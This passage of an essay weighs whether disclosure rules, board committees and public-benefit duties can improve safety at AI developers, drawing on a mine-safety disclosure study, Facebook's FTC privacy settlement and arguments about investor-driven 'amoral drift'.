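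*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) uses data from 2002 to 2013 to compare mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. It measures how much each group changed after the rule took effect and subtracts one change from the other, which cancels out anything that affected all mines equally, such as better equipment.

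| Outcome | Mines under the rule | Other mines | Change at mines under the rule, relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety citations per hour of inspection | 2,726 | 23,533 | 11% fewer |
| Serious injuries per hour worked | 2,168 | 8,321 | 13% fewer |
| Coal mined per hour worked | Coal mines only | Coal mines only | 7.1% less |

A serious injury was one that killed or permanently disabled a miner, or kept the miner off work for at least a week. Mines under the rule averaged 1.45 of these per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 people work in a year. A 13% reduction would mean roughly one fewer serious injury a year for every 530 workers.

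This improvement cost the companies money, because lower productivity raised their labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. (The paper's abstract and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* give 0.9% as the fall in productivity, but the body of the paper gives that fall as 7.1%.) So there is good evidence that disclosure can make companies give up some output for safety.

Christensen and colleagues tested the objection that public anger after the disaster may have affected companies with listed shares more than private ones. They looked at a 2006 safety law that followed an earlier disaster and applied to every mine, and found that the two groups responded to it in much the same way. Minor citations, which companies did not have to report, also fell, which suggests that inspectors had not started recording serious violations as minor ones to spare companies the publicity.

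The reason the rule worked is less certain. In the two days after a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.41% relative to the market. After a company's first such announcement, the average fall was 2.02%. Before the rule, when the orders appeared only on the regulator's website, investors showed no measurable reaction. According to Chicago Booth, mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company announced an order on Form 8-K.

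However, several of the share-price results were only weakly significant, and about three-quarters of the companies never filed such an announcement. Managers may also have acted because they now had to certify reports that included their safety records. The later journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), also treats greater awareness as the likely explanation.

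Restaurant hygiene grades, another natural experiment, show why published scores can be unreliable evidence. Christensen and colleagues report that Jin and Leslie (2003) found inspectors became more likely to give a score just above a grade boundary once they knew customers would see the grades. Some of the improvement in grades could therefore have come from lenient inspectors rather than cleaner kitchens. For the same reason, the fall in serious injuries in the mine study is more convincing than the fall in citations.

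### Why voluntary committees are hard to study

The effect of a board committee is harder to measure. Companies usually choose whether to have a sustainability or ethics committee, and those that have one may already care more about the subject. If they also have better safety records, the committee may not be the cause.

A committee can easily lead a company to publish longer reports and announce more targets without treating its workers or customers differently. The company's ratings may also improve if the raters rely on those reports. To detect a change in conduct, researchers need a measure that the company does not write itself, such as injuries, emissions or fines, and they need to compare the company with similar ones that have no committee.

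When a regulator forces a company to set up a committee, the first difficulty does not arise, because the company did not choose the committee. But a single company still provides no comparison group.

### Facebook's privacy committee

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The company also had to create a privacy committee of independent directors. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), from which two commissioners dissented, sets out the terms.

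Managers must brief the committee every quarter on Facebook's privacy programme and any material risks. An outside assessor also meets with the committee every quarter, partly without managers present. The assessor cannot rely mainly on what managers say, and Facebook needs the approval of a majority of the committee to appoint or remove the assessor. According to the FTC, the chief executive cannot remove the committee's members, and shareholders need a supermajority to do so without cause.

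The order's section on the committee gives the committee no right to publish, no power to compel disclosure and no veto over products. The section also leaves directors' fiduciary duties unchanged, so directors do not have to put privacy ahead of profit. If outside developers misuse the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must report this within 30 days of confirming it, but only to the assessor and the FTC.

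The FTC's majority predicted that any deviations from the order would probably be "detected and remedied quickly" (FTC, 2019). The assessor detected problems within months. In its first report, which Facebook submitted in July 2021, it found that the main elements of a privacy programme were in place but that "gaps and weaknesses" required substantial further work and investment.

In 2023 the FTC alleged in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to establish an effective privacy programme. The FTC blacked out most of the assessor's detailed findings in the public version, so Facebook users learned that the programme had weaknesses but not much about what they were.

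These allegations are weak evidence that the committee failed. The assessor's report covered only the programme's first six months, when some gaps were likely. The FTC also accused Meta of misleading users about a messaging app for children and about data sharing with app developers, but that conduct ran from December 2017 to June 2020, before Facebook's late August 2020 deadline to set up the committee.

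There is no good evidence that the committee succeeded either. If it pressed managers to fix the problems, it did so in private. Even a clear improvement would be hard to credit to the committee, because the settlement also strengthened the outside assessments Facebook already had to undergo and required Mark Zuckerberg to personally certify the company's compliance.

The FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. That would have given the assessor something close to a veto over releases, which the committee never had. The proposal suggests that the FTC no longer thought information and private meetings were enough.

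Meta went to court to block the change and lost at first, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in May 2025, according to the FTC's *Litigation Status Report June 2026* (2026). The government argues that Meta accepted the settlement knowing that the law allowed the FTC to modify its own orders, as MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026) reported. On 12 November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing that only the court had authority over the settlement, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (2026).

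A more recent settlement gives the public more information. In August 2026 a judge approved an agreement between Meta and 29 states over alleged harms to children and teenagers, which Meta denied. An outside auditor, chosen by Meta and a committee of the states, will check whether Meta makes the promised changes and publish summaries of its reports, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. It is too early to tell whether this works better.

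### Public benefit duties in court

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a legal duty to weigh its public purpose, which could in principle partly substitute for a committee. But as of early December 2026, no court was known to have held a PBC liable for neglecting its purpose. Delaware's first ruling on these duties, in July 2026, came in a case where stockholders challenged a financing and did not claim that the company had abandoned its mission.

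Two prominent lawsuits against OpenAI have not produced a ruling on whether the directors of its for-profit company properly balanced profit against the company's public benefit. Elon Musk lost one because he sued too late. In the other, California accuses the company of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance.

The lack of successful claims does not show that public benefit corporations have kept their promises. Few of the stockholders entitled to sue would pay lawyers to make their own company less profitable, and the law protects directors who consider the public benefit and then choose profit. The threat of such a lawsuit therefore gives an AI developer's directors little reason to disclose a safety problem.

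### The argument of amoral drift

If the courts rarely enforce a company's mission, other pressures may matter more. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that investors, suppliers and key staff can pull an AI company back toward profit whatever its charter says. The argument has several steps:

1. A company adopts a public mission and limits investors' power over its directors, so that they can put the mission first.
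2. It still needs a great deal of money, and investors who cannot outvote the directors can refuse to fund the next round.
3. It also depends on a few suppliers of computing power, who can press for commercial terms and may be investors themselves.
4. Its most valuable employees may own shares that gain from growth, and they can leave for a rival.
5. Directors who resist these groups risk losing the company's money, computers or staff. They therefore give way, and the company comes to behave like an ordinary business without changing its charter.

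OpenAI's reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 fits this argument well, because the employees and Microsoft pressed for his return without having a vote on the board. Anthropic faces similar pressure from Google's funding terms and its own computing bills, even though its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the directors.

The same groups can also push a company toward safety. Some of OpenAI's and Google's employees have objected publicly to their employers' decisions. In the mine study, investors sold shares after companies disclosed serious dangers, and the companies' safety records improved. This is probably the best reply to the argument, because directors do not have to be stronger than investors if investors themselves penalise unsafe conduct. Investors can do that only if they know about the problem, so disclosure may partly counter the drift.

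But investors may welcome a dangerous advance if they expect higher profits and the harm would fall on other people.

The theory is also difficult to test, because no decision could count against it if a release is treated as drift and a delay as clever business. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 despite its investors, suppliers and employee shareholders, but a critic could reply that the company was protecting its reputation after the Hugging Face attack, and might be right. The best test would be a case in which a company gave up a large profit for safety, with little prospect of earning it back.

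### Can corporate governance replace regulation?

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, drew five lessons and "one dire warning" from the turmoil at OpenAI. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he thinks that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". He also thinks good governance could help during a transition, but that only governments can regulate catastrophic risks in the long term.

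His argument is strongest for harms that spread far beyond the company. A board can stop its own company's model but not a competitor's, and the people at risk have no vote on either board. A regulator can impose the same rule on every developer in its jurisdiction, which reduces the advantage of being less careful.

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, points out that society has long experience of companies developing new technologies that could both improve lives and cause massive harm. He draws lessons from that experience for companies' internal governance and for the outside rules that govern them. On this approach, a safety committee can be worth having even if it does not replace a regulator.

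The mine study supports combining disclosure with inspections. Inspectors visited underground mines at least four times a year and could fine their owners, and some violations led to closures. The regulator imposed more than $152 million in fines in 2011. Disclosure improved safety in mines already subject to this system, so the study is not evidence that disclosure would have worked without inspections.

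Tallarita's critics can also point out that regulators are slow. The FTC proposed stricter terms for Meta in 2023 and was still fighting over its authority to impose them more than three years later. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. Someone inside the company has to be able to act sooner, even if governments eventually set the rules.

### What carries over to AI developers

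Information that is already public can still change a company's conduct when it reaches a new audience. This finding from the mines probably applies to AI. AI developers spread their accounts of safety problems across blog posts, technical reports and documents that accompany new models. A complete list in an annual report would help investors compare companies and directors notice a pattern. The disclosures would affect Anthropic's share price. OpenAI has no listed shares, but its private investors could read the list before they put in more money.

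The mine rule also had no materiality threshold, so companies had to report serious citations whether or not investors were likely to care. Omitting the threshold would matter even more for AI, because the largest developers could otherwise treat many dangerous incidents as immaterial.

The 11% and 13% effects do not carry over to AI developers. Mine injuries are countable events, and every mine used the same definitions. Misreporting them could lead to up to five years in prison, and government inspectors visited the mines themselves. In AI, the developer usually runs the tests, looks for problems and decides what counts as one. Even the figure of more than 80 incidents in California's lawsuit came from OpenAI's own reports to investigators.

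If an AI developer reported 13% fewer incidents next year, its models might be safer, or its staff might have run fewer tests or classified more cases as minor. The restaurant inspectors who rounded up scores did not work for the restaurants, but employees who classify incidents at an AI company often own its shares. A disclosure law for AI would need common definitions and some outside inspection before incident counts could show much about safety.

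Acting on a problem may also cost an AI developer much more than it cost the mining companies. At the mining companies' rate of 0.9% of revenue, safety would have cost Anthropic about $150 million in the third quarter of 2026, but delaying a major model for several months while a rival launched could cost billions. As in the expected-cost example at the start, the more a company gains from early release, the greater the chance of exposure must be to change its decision.

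The mine study also measured fairly common injuries. Christensen and colleagues cite a count of only five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, too few to show whether disclosure prevents them. The catastrophes that worry Tallarita would be even rarer, so a fall in routine AI incidents would not show that the risk of catastrophe had fallen.
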